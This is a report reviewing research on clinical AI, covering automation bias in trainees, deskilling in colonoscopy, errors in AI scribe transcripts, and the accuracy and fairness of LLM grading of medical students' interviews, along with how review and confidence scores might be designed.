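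A hospital can estimate how often its AI scribe makes serious errors without keeping every recording. If the true rate is 5%, a random sample of 200 consultations would usually give an estimate within about 3 percentage points. The hospital could ask those patients for consent, keep their audio until reviewers had compared it with the notes, and delete other recordings on the normal schedule.

But a sample would probably not include the man with the false aspirin allergy. To correct his record a year later, the hospital would have to keep every patient's transcript, and perhaps the audio, for at least that long. Whether that is worth the loss of privacy depends partly on how often an old transcript would settle a question that the patient could not, and no one seems to have measured this.

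## Are students and trainees more easily misled, and do skills suffer?

Students and trainees usually follow wrong AI advice more often than experienced staff do, though the gap ranges from slight to very large. There is less evidence on how AI affects skills in the long run, and it is mixed. The two problems can occur separately. A student who accepts a wrong diagnosis may still become an excellent doctor, and even software that is never wrong may keep a student from learning to manage without it. Experienced doctors may instead get worse at a task they already do well once software does part of it.

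### The same wrong advice for learners and staff

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, mostly in the UK and Ireland, to look for abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. Participants judged each image alone, then saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally saw the AI's decision with a percentage confidence. The study ran from March to November 2021 and used an image classifier that the researchers had trained. The classifier made real errors, rather than errors planted by the researchers, and was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

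When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell 9.6 percentage points, from 59.0% to 49.4%, compared with 4.3 points for qualified radiographers and 4.8 points for all participants.

These figures are weak evidence that students and radiographers differ. Students made only 53 final decisions after wrong advice, and radiographers made 39. The percentages also average across examinations, so an examination that few people saw counts as much as one that many saw. If every decision counts equally, the students' fall shrinks to 6.4 percentage points, while the radiographers' stays at about 4. Participants also gave their first answers after seeing only one image at a time and their last after seeing the whole examination, so the AI may not have caused all of the change.

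Students and radiographers differed more clearly in how often they changed their minds. Students reported that the AI's verdict had changed their diagnosis 33% of the time, compared with 19% for radiographers. Both groups' trust fell by 0.7 points on a 0-to-5 scale, although nobody told them which verdicts were wrong.

A larger Swedish experiment found a much smaller effect of experience. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 73 medical students and 186 primary care physicians between September 2023 and June 2024. Participants diagnosed all the images alone, then again with probabilities that they believed came from an AI. The researchers had made these up, and they pointed to the wrong diagnosis for three images. The results for those three were:

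| Clinical experience | Right without advice | Right after wrong advice | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | about 58% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | about 55% |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | about 52% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | about 47% |

Hedman and colleagues conclude that wrong AI suggestions did not mislead the most experienced physicians, yet this group's accuracy fell by 20 points, more than any other group's. They base this conclusion on a ratio they call automation bias, which is the number of right answers people gave up after wrong advice divided by the number they kept. They treat a ratio below 1 as a sign that the AI did not mislead people. The most experienced physicians had a ratio of 0.9, which means they gave up nearly half of their right answers. Students gave up a larger share, but their accuracy fell by slightly fewer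 points because they had fewer right answers to lose.

The three images were also unusually hard. Some of the changes of answer were probably random, since participants gave up 9% of their right answers even when the AI agreed with them.

The largest difference comes from a study of 20 radiology residents in Turkey, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026). Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues used ChatGPT-4 Turbo to write 15 fictional breast imaging reports, each with an estimated cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with an estimate that was deliberately wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw one version of each case, without images.

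The ten residents in their first three years chose the right management in 77.3% of cases with a sensible estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. The ten advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, scored 90.7% and 89.3%. When a wrong estimate made a cancer look less dangerous, the junior group scored 48%, compared with 92% when the estimate was right.

The advanced residents' odds of following a wrong estimate were about a tenth of the junior residents' (odds ratio 0.09), which does not mean that they followed one a tenth as often. In the management choices, junior residents chose wrongly 54.7% of the time after a wrong estimate (odds of 1.2), and advanced residents 10.7% of the time (odds of 0.12). The odds ratio there is 0.10, but the advanced residents' error rate was about a fifth of the junior residents'.

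Part of the gap between junior and advanced residents may reflect differences in skill. Every resident saw estimates, so a junior who would have made the same mistake alone counts as misled. Even with sensible estimates, the junior group put cancers in the right category only 44% of the time. Junior residents had some doubts about the wrong estimates, giving them a median confidence rating of 3 out of 5, compared with 1 from advanced residents.

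Practice in the specific task being tested may explain why experience mattered much more in Turkey than in Sweden. The advanced residents in the Turkish study had trained in that task, while the Swedish study measured experience in years of clinical work, during which clinicians may have seen few difficult eardrums. The mammography experiment, in which very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions best, fits this pattern.

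### Why learners may also gain most from correct advice

Learners make more mistakes on their own, so correct AI advice can prevent more of them. They also tend to change their minds more readily, which helps when the AI is right and hurts when it is wrong.

Suppose a student working alone is right in 50% of cases and a specialist in 90%. Suppose also that when the AI disagrees with them, the student adopts its answer 50% of the time and the specialist 10% of the time.

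| | Alone | When the AI is right | When the AI is wrong | Overall, if the AI is right in 80% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 50% | 75% | 25% | 65% |
| Specialist | 90% | 91% | 81% | 89% |

The AI misleads the student far more than the specialist, and yet she gains 15 points overall while the specialist loses one. In general, if a person is right in a share *a* of cases, the AI is right in a share *q*, and their errors are unrelated, then adopting the AI's answer in a share *s* of disagreements changes accuracy by:

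*s* × (*q* − *a*)

The student scores higher with the AI because it is better than she is. She is still a poor overseer, because she is right in only a quarter of the cases where the AI is wrong, and her 65% is well below the 80% the AI achieves alone. A hospital should not rely on her to catch the AI's errors, even though a school may welcome her higher score.

Learners do not always gain more from correct advice than experienced staff do. The radiography students gained 13.0 points and the qualified radiographers 14.7. In Sweden, students gained 14 points and the most experienced physicians 16. The Swedish students had little more room to improve than those physicians, because without advice they had been right almost as often on the same images (69% and 71%).

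The evidence that AI helps learners is better in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the software marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled randomized trials to reach the conclusion in its title. In one such trial, *Impact of an artificial intelligence‐aided endoscopic diagnosis system on improving endoscopy quality*, six trainees examined 231 patients in pairs with experts. The trainees missed 25.6% of adenomas with Fujifilm's CAD EYE and 38.6% without it, although the share of patients in whom they found any adenoma did not differ significantly.

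### Writing the note first

In the Yale scribe study, Talwalkar and colleagues gave the 47 volunteers, students who had not yet begun their clinical placements, 48 hours to combine the note they had already submitted with the AI's version into a "hybrid" note. Trained fourth-year students scored each student's original and hybrid notes on ten elements, without knowing which was which.

The quality of the notes hardly changed except in the chief complaint, the short statement of why the patient came. Fully acceptable entries fell from 21 to 16, and unacceptable ones rose from 3 to 7. To get full marks, an entry had to state how long the symptom had lasted, and only 8 of the 47 AI notes did so in that section. Some students had apparently replaced a complete entry with the AI's shorter one.

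Writing first may have protected the rest of the note. Students had decided what mattered before they saw the AI's version, and they could check it for omissions against a complete text of their own. After comparing the two, 26 of the 47 agreed that the AI note left out important details. Any protection was incomplete, however, because the chief complaint section still declined.

However, every student wrote first, so the study cannot show whether they would have done just as well starting from the AI's draft. Talwalkar and colleagues also did not score the AI notes separately, so it is unknown how many errors the students had to catch. Most of the students' own notes already scored close to full marks, which left little room for improvement.

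Of the 12 students with the lowest-scoring original notes, 9 improved, while 8 of the top 12 got worse. The weakest students seemed to benefit, but chance alone could produce much of this pattern. A note can score badly partly because the rater was strict that day, and the next score will then tend to be higher even if the student has not improved. Scores that were high partly by luck tend to fall for the same reason.

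About two-thirds of the students thought the AI note would be helpful as a first draft, which is how clinics normally use scribes. Starting from a draft would save time, but students would then see the AI's account before forming their own. About a fifth thought regular use might make it harder to learn to write good notes.

### Can experienced doctors lose a skill?

Scientific American cites a survey of US health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians were worried about losing their skills to AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the best-known evidence that this happens, a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish endoscopy centres.

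The centres introduced Olympus's ENDO-AID in late 2021 and then did colonoscopies with or without it, depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

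The study had no comparison group of centres that had not adopted AI, so something else that changed over those months may have caused the fall. The earlier and later patients also differed, but the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and that difference should have raised detection slightly. Zhou identifies more serious gaps. The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find, and it is unclear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to an examination without AI.

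It is also unclear whether the fall harmed patients. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was the same in both periods. Doctors found six cancers before and eight after, but these numbers are too small to rule out a change.

In an eye-tracking study that Zhou cites, endoscopists' eyes travelled less across the screen when the software was on, which suggests how a skill might decline. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the software's marker may search less thoroughly when the software is off.

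The study drew several published replies. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer to call the effect "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and can focus on others, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. On this view, the change is dangerous only if hospitals let clinicians lose the ability to work without AI. The letter recommends measuring performance separately with and without AI and scheduling regular sessions with the software off.

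This is a reasonable account of how work might change. But in the Polish study, the endoscopists found adenomas in fewer patients when the AI was off, and the study did not show that they improved at anything else.

Another objection, which one expert quoted by the Science Media Centre describes without endorsing, is that the loss of skill hardly matters if doctors and AI together find more cancers. This would be more convincing if the software could replace the whole search, but it can mark only what the camera shows. In a letter published alongside one by van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov point out that current systems do not warn a doctor who has left part of the bowel wall unexposed. They worry most about trainees, who may learn to look for the AI's markings instead of for polyps.

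In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a source of hypotheses, not a definitive result. They also suggest that a loss of skill could make AI look better than it is in randomized trials. Suppose endoscopists find adenomas in 36% of patients before they start using AI, in 40% with AI, and in 30% without it once they have become used to it. A trial with these endoscopists would report a benefit of 10 percentage points, although the improvement on their original performance would be 4. Zhou notes that this effect would be hard to establish without checking whether the doctors in each trial's control group had used AI before.

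### What happens to learners over time

A Norwegian study followed both learners and experienced endoscopists. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, recorded 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Seven of the 13 endoscopists were relatively inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies behind them. Each worked without AI, then with Medtronic's GI Genius, then without it again. The researchers counted how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

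| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced group while it was on, but neither group showed clear signs of a lasting gain or loss afterwards. Adjusted for differences between patients, the inexperienced group's odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 1.03 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34).

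From a starting point of 31.9%, that interval is roughly 27% to 39%. The study therefore can't rule out either a loss almost as large as the one in Poland or a lasting gain as large as the temporary one. Three of the seven inexperienced endoscopists performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

The Norwegian and Polish results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. A third team followed endoscopists for three years and reports in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that their detection without AI did not decline, and that the best performers may have carried over skills from working with it. But those endoscopists may have improved simply through practice.

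Practice also makes the Norwegian result harder to interpret. The inexperienced group performed its last colonoscopies an average of 17 months after its first, and one might expect people to improve in that time. The same result might therefore appear if AI had slowed their learning. However, Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier work in which trainees' detection levelled off after their first 300 colonoscopies, so perhaps the group had little left to learn.

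To find out whether AI prevents people from acquiring a skill, researchers need a comparison group that learns without it. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) retrospectively compared the independent work of six endoscopists, some trained with AI and some without. Those trained with AI had better quality measures, but with only six people, one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

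The longitudinal evidence on learners covers only how they gain and lose one skill, finding polyps. So far it gives no sign that AI harms that skill, though a modest effect could have been missed. The experiments with wrong advice each tested learners only briefly, so they do not show whether the same people become harder to mislead as they gain experience.

These results may not apply to writing notes, because a trainee who gets a finished note from an AI scribe may never have to work out which findings matter. When she sees a marker on a polyp, she gets an example of what to look for and still has to judge it herself.

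### When should trainees start using AI scribes?

Chen, Leung and Bajra (2026), in *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes*, argue that trainees should first show they can write a good note alone, because writing a note is practice in clinical reasoning. A student has to select the important findings, connect them and justify a plan, and she learns partly through the difficulty of doing this. If software takes over too early, she may never develop the ability, which educators call "never-skilling".

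According to the editorial, Abernethy and colleagues reached a similar position after a pilot with internal medicine residents at Johns Hopkins. They want residents to show they can write notes competently before they use a scribe, and to be taught about invented statements and biases such as stigmatizing language.

Talwalkar and colleagues are more open to early use. Students will almost certainly meet scribes at work, so keeping the tools away from them may be bad teaching, especially in a profession that trains people largely through practice. A scribe might also free a student's attention for other parts of the task. Their paper acknowledges that early exposure could make students feel inadequate, while later use as a true first draft could save time but leave trainees too dependent on AI. (One of its authors represents the university's health system on an advisory committee for Abridge,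 which made the scribe.)

The two sides are closer than they may appear, because both want safeguards and value independent writing. A student who writes a full note before seeing the AI's version still gets the practice that Chen and colleagues want to protect. It is less clear whether trainees get that practice on a busy ward, where nobody requires them to write first and the AI's draft is already in the chart.

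Much of the disagreement is about whether people can learn to check notes without first learning to write them. A trainee who has never had to decide what belongs in a note may not notice what the AI has left out. But she might learn to notice omissions equally well by correcting many faulty drafts. Talwalkar and colleagues call for randomized trials that compare starting with the AI's note to starting with one's own. Such a trial would need to test students months later on writing a note without AI and on finding planted errors in an AI draft, because a good note written with AI at the end of the course would not show that they could do either.

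### Teaching learners to catch errors

The general AI course in the Pakistani trial did not stop planted errors from misleading physicians. *When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict* (Heslin, 2026) proposes a more specific way to teach, though it still needs testing. In one of the paper's invented cases, a student examines a 52-year-old woman with sharp chest pain that gets worse when pressed. Her ECG is normal and the student plans to send her home, but the software rates her risk as intermediate and recommends admission.

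Heslin suggests that the teacher work through the disagreement in four steps: surface, explore, evaluate and decide. The student explains her reasoning and states where the AI differs. They discuss which facts she and the AI each relied on, including whether the AI considered the examination or only the words "chest pain". They then consider what could go wrong under each plan, and the student justifies a decision and arranges follow-up. The discussion can be short enough to fit into a shift.

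This would give students practice in defending sound judgements and abandoning poor ones. But it starts from a disagreement between the student and the AI, so a student who has already accepted the AI's wrong answer would have nothing to discuss. The teacher would have to ask for the student's opinion before she sees the AI's answer, or include cases in which she and the AI agree on a wrong answer.

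Heslin also recommends simulated cases with immediate feedback. Schools should test whether that works before relying on it, because the nurses and physicians in the vignette pilot still accepted wrong recommendations despite getting feedback after every case.

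## Can AI transcripts and notes be used to give learners feedback and grades?

AI transcripts and notes can help teachers give better feedback, at least when the teacher watched the interview and can correct the draft. The case for using them in grading is weaker. AI scores often match human scores well on whether a student asked a particular question, but less well on communication and reasoning. An error in the transcript can also make a student lose a mark, and the error can't be detected from the final score.

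### One dropped question

In an examination, a student asks, "Are you allergic to any medicines?" and the standardized patient replies that penicillin gives him a rash. Software transcribes the recording. An LLM then searches the transcript for evidence on each checklist item, writes a comment for the student and gives a score.

If the speech recognizer drops a student's question about allergies, the LLM marks the item as missed and advises the student to ask next time. It may do the same if the software attributes the question to the patient. Conversely, if the patient asks whether he should mention his allergies and the software attributes this to the student, she gets a mark she did not earn.

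The comment and the score agree only because both are based on the same faulty transcript. A teacher who checks them against that transcript will find nothing wrong. She can catch the error only if she remembers the interview or listens to the recording.

*Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (Nolan and Burke, 2026) measured how often software makes such errors. In May and June 2025, Nolan and Burke used Google's NotebookLM, then running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, to transcribe 12 interviews between third-year students and standardized patients. They compared the results with transcripts a physician had made by hand, so the errors they counted came from the software.

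An average interview lasted 14 minutes and contained 2,226 words. The software dropped 51 words, replaced 22 and added 9, a word error rate (WER) of 3.7%. It attributed another 48 words (2.2%) to the wrong speaker. Most of these errors were harmless, but in each interview about 19 wrong words or phrases and 5 speaker errors changed the meaning.

The software dropped or replaced only 1.9% of the students' words, compared with 7.2% of the patients'. This helps with grading because most checklist items depend on what the student said. But errors varied widely between interviews. The software attributed 3 words to the wrong speaker in one interview and 141 in another. Interviews with one of the three patient actors averaged 24 word errors that changed the meaning, while those with another averaged 16. With four interviews per actor, this difference could be chance, but the first actor and the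 students also talked over each other far more often, which should not affect a student's grade.

Better recordings make transcripts more accurate. When pairs of people re-enacted six of the interviews near a microphone in a quiet room, the software dropped or replaced 1.0% of words, down from 3.2%. The transcripts still had about 10 errors per interview that changed the meaning, and the re-enactments lacked the overlapping speech of a real conversation. Telling the software which medical terms to expect made no difference.

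How many marks these errors would have cost is unknown, because Nolan and Burke used handmade transcripts when they tested AI scoring.

### Feedback written from a transcript

Transcripts were useful for feedback before LLMs could write feedback. *Do clinical interview transcripts generated by speech recognition software improve clinical reasoning* (Shikino, Tsukamoto and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 79 fifth-year students at Chiba University in Japan in 2016 and 2017. Each student interviewed a standardized patient and then received feedback from a teacher who had watched. During the feedback, the teacher went through a transcript from the speech recognizer AmiVoice with 39 students and an audio recording with the other 40. A week later, each student interviewed another patient with a different illness.

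| | Transcript, first and second interview | Audio, first and second interview |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 51% and 90% | 58% and 68% |
| Overall competence (1 to 9) | 5.2 and 7.4 | 5.6 and 6.1 |
| Checklist score (out of 20) | 12.2 and 16.1 | 13.1 and 13.8 |

Feedback took 23 minutes with a transcript and 28 with audio. The teachers who scored the second interview did not know which kind of feedback the student had received, so the higher scores are unlikely to reflect favouritism. The difference in diagnosis was barely statistically significant, while the differences in the other two scores were much clearer. Transcripts may have helped because a teacher can find and point to a sentence more easily in a text than in a recording.

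The transcripts in Chiba were unlikely to mislead anyone for long, because the teacher had seen the interview and the student had just taken part in it. The teachers also decided for themselves what to say.

A trial at Yale went further and had an LLM draft the written feedback. Talwalkar, Chartash and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes to Create Educational Feedback Notes for Medical Students*, randomly assigned 13 instructors to write feedback with or without AI after an interviewing workshop for first-year students in March and April 2025. All the instructors watched the interviews and gave spoken feedback in the room. Six then wrote their comments unaided. For the other seven, the scribe Abridge transcribed the session and GPT-4o summarized the spoken feedback, with instructions not to add any of its own. These instructors edited the summaries before submitting them.

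Two raters gave each comment up to five points for including elements of good feedback, such as what the student did well and how. The median was 3 for edited AI summaries and 2 for comments that instructors wrote alone. Instructors with AI submitted feedback for 97% of their students, compared with 84% for instructors without it.

The edited summaries had a median of 313 words, compared with 46 for the unaided comments, so they had far more room to include all five elements. The raters were not supposed to know which comments came from AI, but they correctly guessed the source of 90 of the 94 comments that instructors submitted. The scale also does not measure accuracy, so a false statement about what a student did well could earn the same point as a true one. This may be why the unedited summaries scored at least as well as the edited ones.

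One of the researchers compared eight unedited summaries with their transcripts. Of 117 statements, 8 misrepresented what had happened and 2 described things that had not happened. The instructors had been in the room and knew they were in a study, but their edits left in one of the misrepresentations and both invented statements, which were the worst errors. Ten errors are too few to estimate how often instructors miss them.

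In the trial by Talwalkar and colleagues, the average workload score was 7 points higher with AI on a 100-point scale, with a confidence interval from 8 points lower to 23 points higher. They report no increase in effort, but a substantial increase is possible. Much of the work was copying text between three systems, which a finished product would not require. The trial did not test whether students learned more from the longer comments.

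### Where AI and human scores agree

Raw agreement can look impressive by chance alone, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e)

Here *p*_o is the share of items on which two raters agree, and *p*_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In their scoring study, Nolan and Burke found a kappa of 0.89 between each LLM and a physician on the 55 history-taking items. All the raters marked about two-thirds of these items as present, so they would have agreed on about 55% by chance. A kappa of 0.89 therefore means they agreed on about 95% and disagreed on roughly 3 items per student. They also disagreed on about 3 of the 19 items about assessment, plan and counselling, where kappa was only 0.62 to 0.64.

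Two other studies used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 1 when raters give every student identical scores and close to 0 when their scores for the same student are no more alike than their scores for different students. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring*, compared DeepSeek-V3 with ten faculty members at a Beijing hospital in scoring 92 fourth-year students who had interviewed an AI patient by voice. Yokose, Hirosawa and colleagues (2025), in *The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students*, compared ChatGPT-4, used in January 2024, with physicians who assessed 11 Japanese students.

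| Study | Measure | History taking | Communication, reasoning or planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolan and Burke | Kappa | 0.89 | 0.62 to 0.64 |
| Gao and colleagues | ICC | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Yokose and colleagues | ICC | 0.36 | 0.12 or less |

Agreement levels can't be compared across rows because the measures, models and rubrics differ, but agreement was highest on history taking each time. For an LLM, judging whether a student explained a diagnosis well takes more interpretation than finding a question about smoking in a transcript.

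A transcript also lacks some of what an examiner judges. Yokose and colleagues gave the physicians video and ChatGPT only text, yet asked both to score the physical examination. AI can assess such skills better with video. AI MedEd Observatory's *What Can AI Do in Medical Education?* summarizes a study by Tekin and colleagues in which AI agreed best with human examiners on clearly visible steps of a procedure, and less well on communication and fine hand movements.

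How accurate an AI appears also depends on how closely its scores have to match the experts'. Geathers, Hicke and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews*, had four LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, score ten recorded interviews on a five-point communication scale. The models gave the experts' exact score 27% to 44% of the time and came within one point 67% to 87% of the time. Coming within one point is a weak test on this scale, because a program that gave every student a 3 would pass it for every score from 2 to 4. GPT-4o gave nearly the same scores in five runs even though they often differed from the experts', so consistency is not evidence of accuracy.

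A school also can't apply one standard correction to AI grades, because the AI is too lenient in some studies and too strict in others. In Japan, ChatGPT-4 gave a median total of 30 out of 36, while physicians gave 24. In *Benefits of Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Clinical Record Rubric Evaluation*, GPT-4 scored reports from a cardiology examination an average of 3.51 points below experts because it applied the checklist too literally. In *ChatGPT for automated grading of short answer questions in mechanical ventilation* (2025), ChatGPT-4o marked postgraduates' written answers 1.34 points too low out of 10, and over 60% of its grades differed from the human grades by more than a high-stakes assessment could accept.

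Human examiners are also an imperfect standard, because they disagree with one another. In *AI-simulated clinical consultations*, three clinicians who scored the same AI-played "student" agreed with one another slightly less (an average kappa of 0.33) than they did with an AI examiner (0.39). In the Beijing study, the median score ranged from 87 to 95 depending on which faculty member was scoring. Some of the difference between AI and faculty scores in these studies therefore comes from inconsistency among the faculty.

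### The same average, different students

The Beijing results show that AI and faculty scores can be similar on average but differ for individual students. The median score was 93 from the AI and 94 from faculty, and each gave 17 of the 92 students more than 95 points, but only 6 students were in both groups. If the school had awarded a distinction for scores above 95, using the AI's scores instead of the faculty's would have changed most of the recipients but not the number of awards.

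A pass mark creates the same problem. For about 95% of students, the faculty score was between 5 points below and 7.5 points above the AI's. If the differences follow a bell curve and are equally large at every level, a student whom faculty place 3 points above the pass mark has about a 29% chance of failing if the AI does the grading. For a student 10 points above it, the chance is less than 1%. In a class with few borderline students, the AI and faculty will therefore agree almost perfectly on who passes, even if the AI is unreliable for the borderline students.

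Gao and colleagues' figures suggest that faculty were more generous than the AI to students with lower scores, although the paper says the AI was relatively generous to them. The trend the paper cites is in the faculty score minus the AI score, and this gap was larger for students with lower average scores. The AI's lowest score was 77, while the lowest from faculty was 84. In *A Medical Large Language Model-Based System Improves History-Taking Performance Among Medical Students*, by contrast, the AI's scores were closer to the middle than a human examiner's, although the averages did not differ significantly. Such a system may pass weak students and hold back strong ones.

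An average accuracy figure can hide errors that speech recognizers make with some accents. Speech recognizers have made more mistakes with Black speakers and with people speaking a second language. Suppose every student in a class of 100 asks 36 of the questions on a checklist, and the pass mark is 34. The software misses 1% of the questions from 90 students and 10% from the 10 students whose accents it handles badly. It misses only 1.9% overall, so it could accurately be reported as capturing 98% of the questions. But those 10 students lose an average of 3.6 marks each, and most of them fail, while nearly everyone else passes.

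Software that mishears a student's accent will probably do so at every station of an examination. A harsh examiner can be just as unfair at one station, but students meet several examiners, so strict and lenient ones partly cancel out. Nolan and Burke found similar transcription error rates for male and female students but did not compare accents. A school could check this itself by scoring a sample of interviews from both the automatic transcript and a corrected one, then counting how many marks change in each group of students.

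### Evidence a student and an examiner can check

A fair process would link each score to the words or actions it is based on. UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas already does this. Shakur, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *OASIS* that the school has scored clinical examinations with AI since fall 2023 and has processed more than 7,000 encounters. For each item, the software stores a score, the supporting evidence and a rationale, and records whether a human evaluator accepted or changed the score.

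Transcript quotes are better evidence for marks a student received than for marks she lost, because the software cannot quote a question that is missing from the transcript. If a question about allergies is missing, it would be more useful to take the examiner to the part of the recording where the student discussed medicines, so that the examiner could listen for the question.

Nothing guarantees that evaluators look at the evidence. At UT Southwestern, an evaluator must review every score before it is final, but evaluators can accept many scores at once if they look clear-cut. If the transcript omitted a question the learner asked, the score would look clear-cut because the transcript would contain no sign of the question. Shakur and colleagues estimate that the system reduces manual grading effort by 95% to 97%. If scoring a recording used to take 20 minutes, an evaluator would now spend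 about one minute on it, which is not enough time to listen to the recording.

They also report a kappa of 0.83 between AI and human scores in one recent deployment, compared with 0.73 between human raters. This is good evidence that the AI scores are usually reasonable, but it does not show how many of the wrong scores evaluators catch. Although the evidence trail is in use, its value as a safeguard is therefore untested.

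### Scoring before seeing the AI's score

An examiner who has already seen the AI's score may drift towards it, as mammogram readers drifted towards the AI's wrong suggestions. Examiners can avoid this by scoring before they see the AI's score. The faculty in Beijing did this, but only to allow a fair comparison, and the study did not test whether it would improve the final grades. Evaluators at UT Southwestern start from the AI's score. *Trustworthy AI-Augmented Objective Structured Clinical Examinations in Nursing Education* (Kubota, Nishimura and colleagues, 2026) proposes much the same order, in which the AI suggests checklist marks and a human rater verifies, edits or rejects them.

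If examiners score every student first, the AI saves them almost no time. A school could instead have examiners independently score only a random sample of students and those near the pass mark. Judging by the Beijing figures, the second group would have to include anyone whose AI score was between about 7 points below the pass mark and 5 points above it.

### A way to appeal

Kubota and colleagues propose a right of appeal, among other safeguards, for high-stakes examinations. Shakur and colleagues describe how an evaluator can override a score, but not how a student could challenge one.

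The closest test comes from outside medicine. *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes* reports randomized trials in which students could ask for a human to regrade any short answer. They did so slightly more often (0.93 percentage points) after human grading than after AI grading. This suggests that AI grading did not produce many obviously unfair marks, but regrade requests don't reveal marks that were too high, because no student asked for a regrade for that reason.

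A grade for an interview is harder to appeal than one for a written answer, because a medical student may not remember whether she asked about allergies, whereas a political science student can reread what she wrote. The medical student would need access to the recording, and the school would have to keep it until the deadline for appeals had passed. Appeals would mostly correct marks that were too low. They would miss students who passed by mistake, who may be the greater danger to patients, and of these safeguards only random checks are likely to find them.

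### Practice feedback and final grades

Schools can accept more errors in practice feedback than in grades, because students can question a comment or try again. Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*, apply this distinction in a proposed scale of how much to entrust to AI. They would allow AI to give formative feedback, with students learning to verify it, but rule out grading without human review. AI could inform higher-stakes decisions only with local validation, audit trails, an accountable human and a means of appeal. Gao and colleagues similarly consider their system suitable for practice but not for deciding on its own who passes.

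Kubota and colleagues propose introducing AI in stages, but they report no trial of the plan. A school would begin with practice sessions, then run mock examinations with AI at only some stations, measuring examiners' agreement, time and corrections. Only stations with clearly observable behaviours and satisfactory results would move on to examinations that count. The Jamieson Lab's *About the Project* page states that UT Southwestern's faculty already use the lab's system for both practice and graded assessments.

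## How should uncertainty be shown and human review arranged?

A mark on an AI output should direct the reviewer to a particular check. Items that could seriously harm a patient should get a mark at a much lower chance of error than other items, because expected harm depends on both the probability and the severity of an error. The evidence on other design choices is thinner, and several popular ideas failed when researchers tested them with clinicians.

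### Whether to show a score

Clinicians ask for confidence scores, but there is little research on how AI systems should present them. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, an interview study, six participants wanted to know how certain a prediction was, and one doctor asked for "shades of confidence". *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found only three papers on how AI systems express confidence, all of which used simulated systems. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a scoping review of medical studies, found two papers on the subject. In one of these two, showing certainty improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI was highly certain.

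The largest experiment, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), showed 5,151 members of the public a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with a confidence label, a percentage, sources or no indicator. The indicators slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw. The experiment measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether any indicator would improve decisions.

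A hospital should decide whether to show an AI's confidence score by testing the score on the hospital's own cases. Showing it helps only if enough of the AI's errors get low scores, because reviewers may check higher-scoring outputs less carefully. If the score cannot separate right outputs from wrong ones, it is better to leave it out, even if clinicians want it.

### Number, words or colour

People disagree about what a confidence percentage means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took 85% to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the software had already checked the answer, so she would not need to.

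In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons liked a certainty score because it was quick to read during an operation. But one asked, "is 75% certain good enough to allow you to drill next to carotid?" Another might accept 80% if the other scores on the screen were in the 60s but reject it if they were in the 90s.

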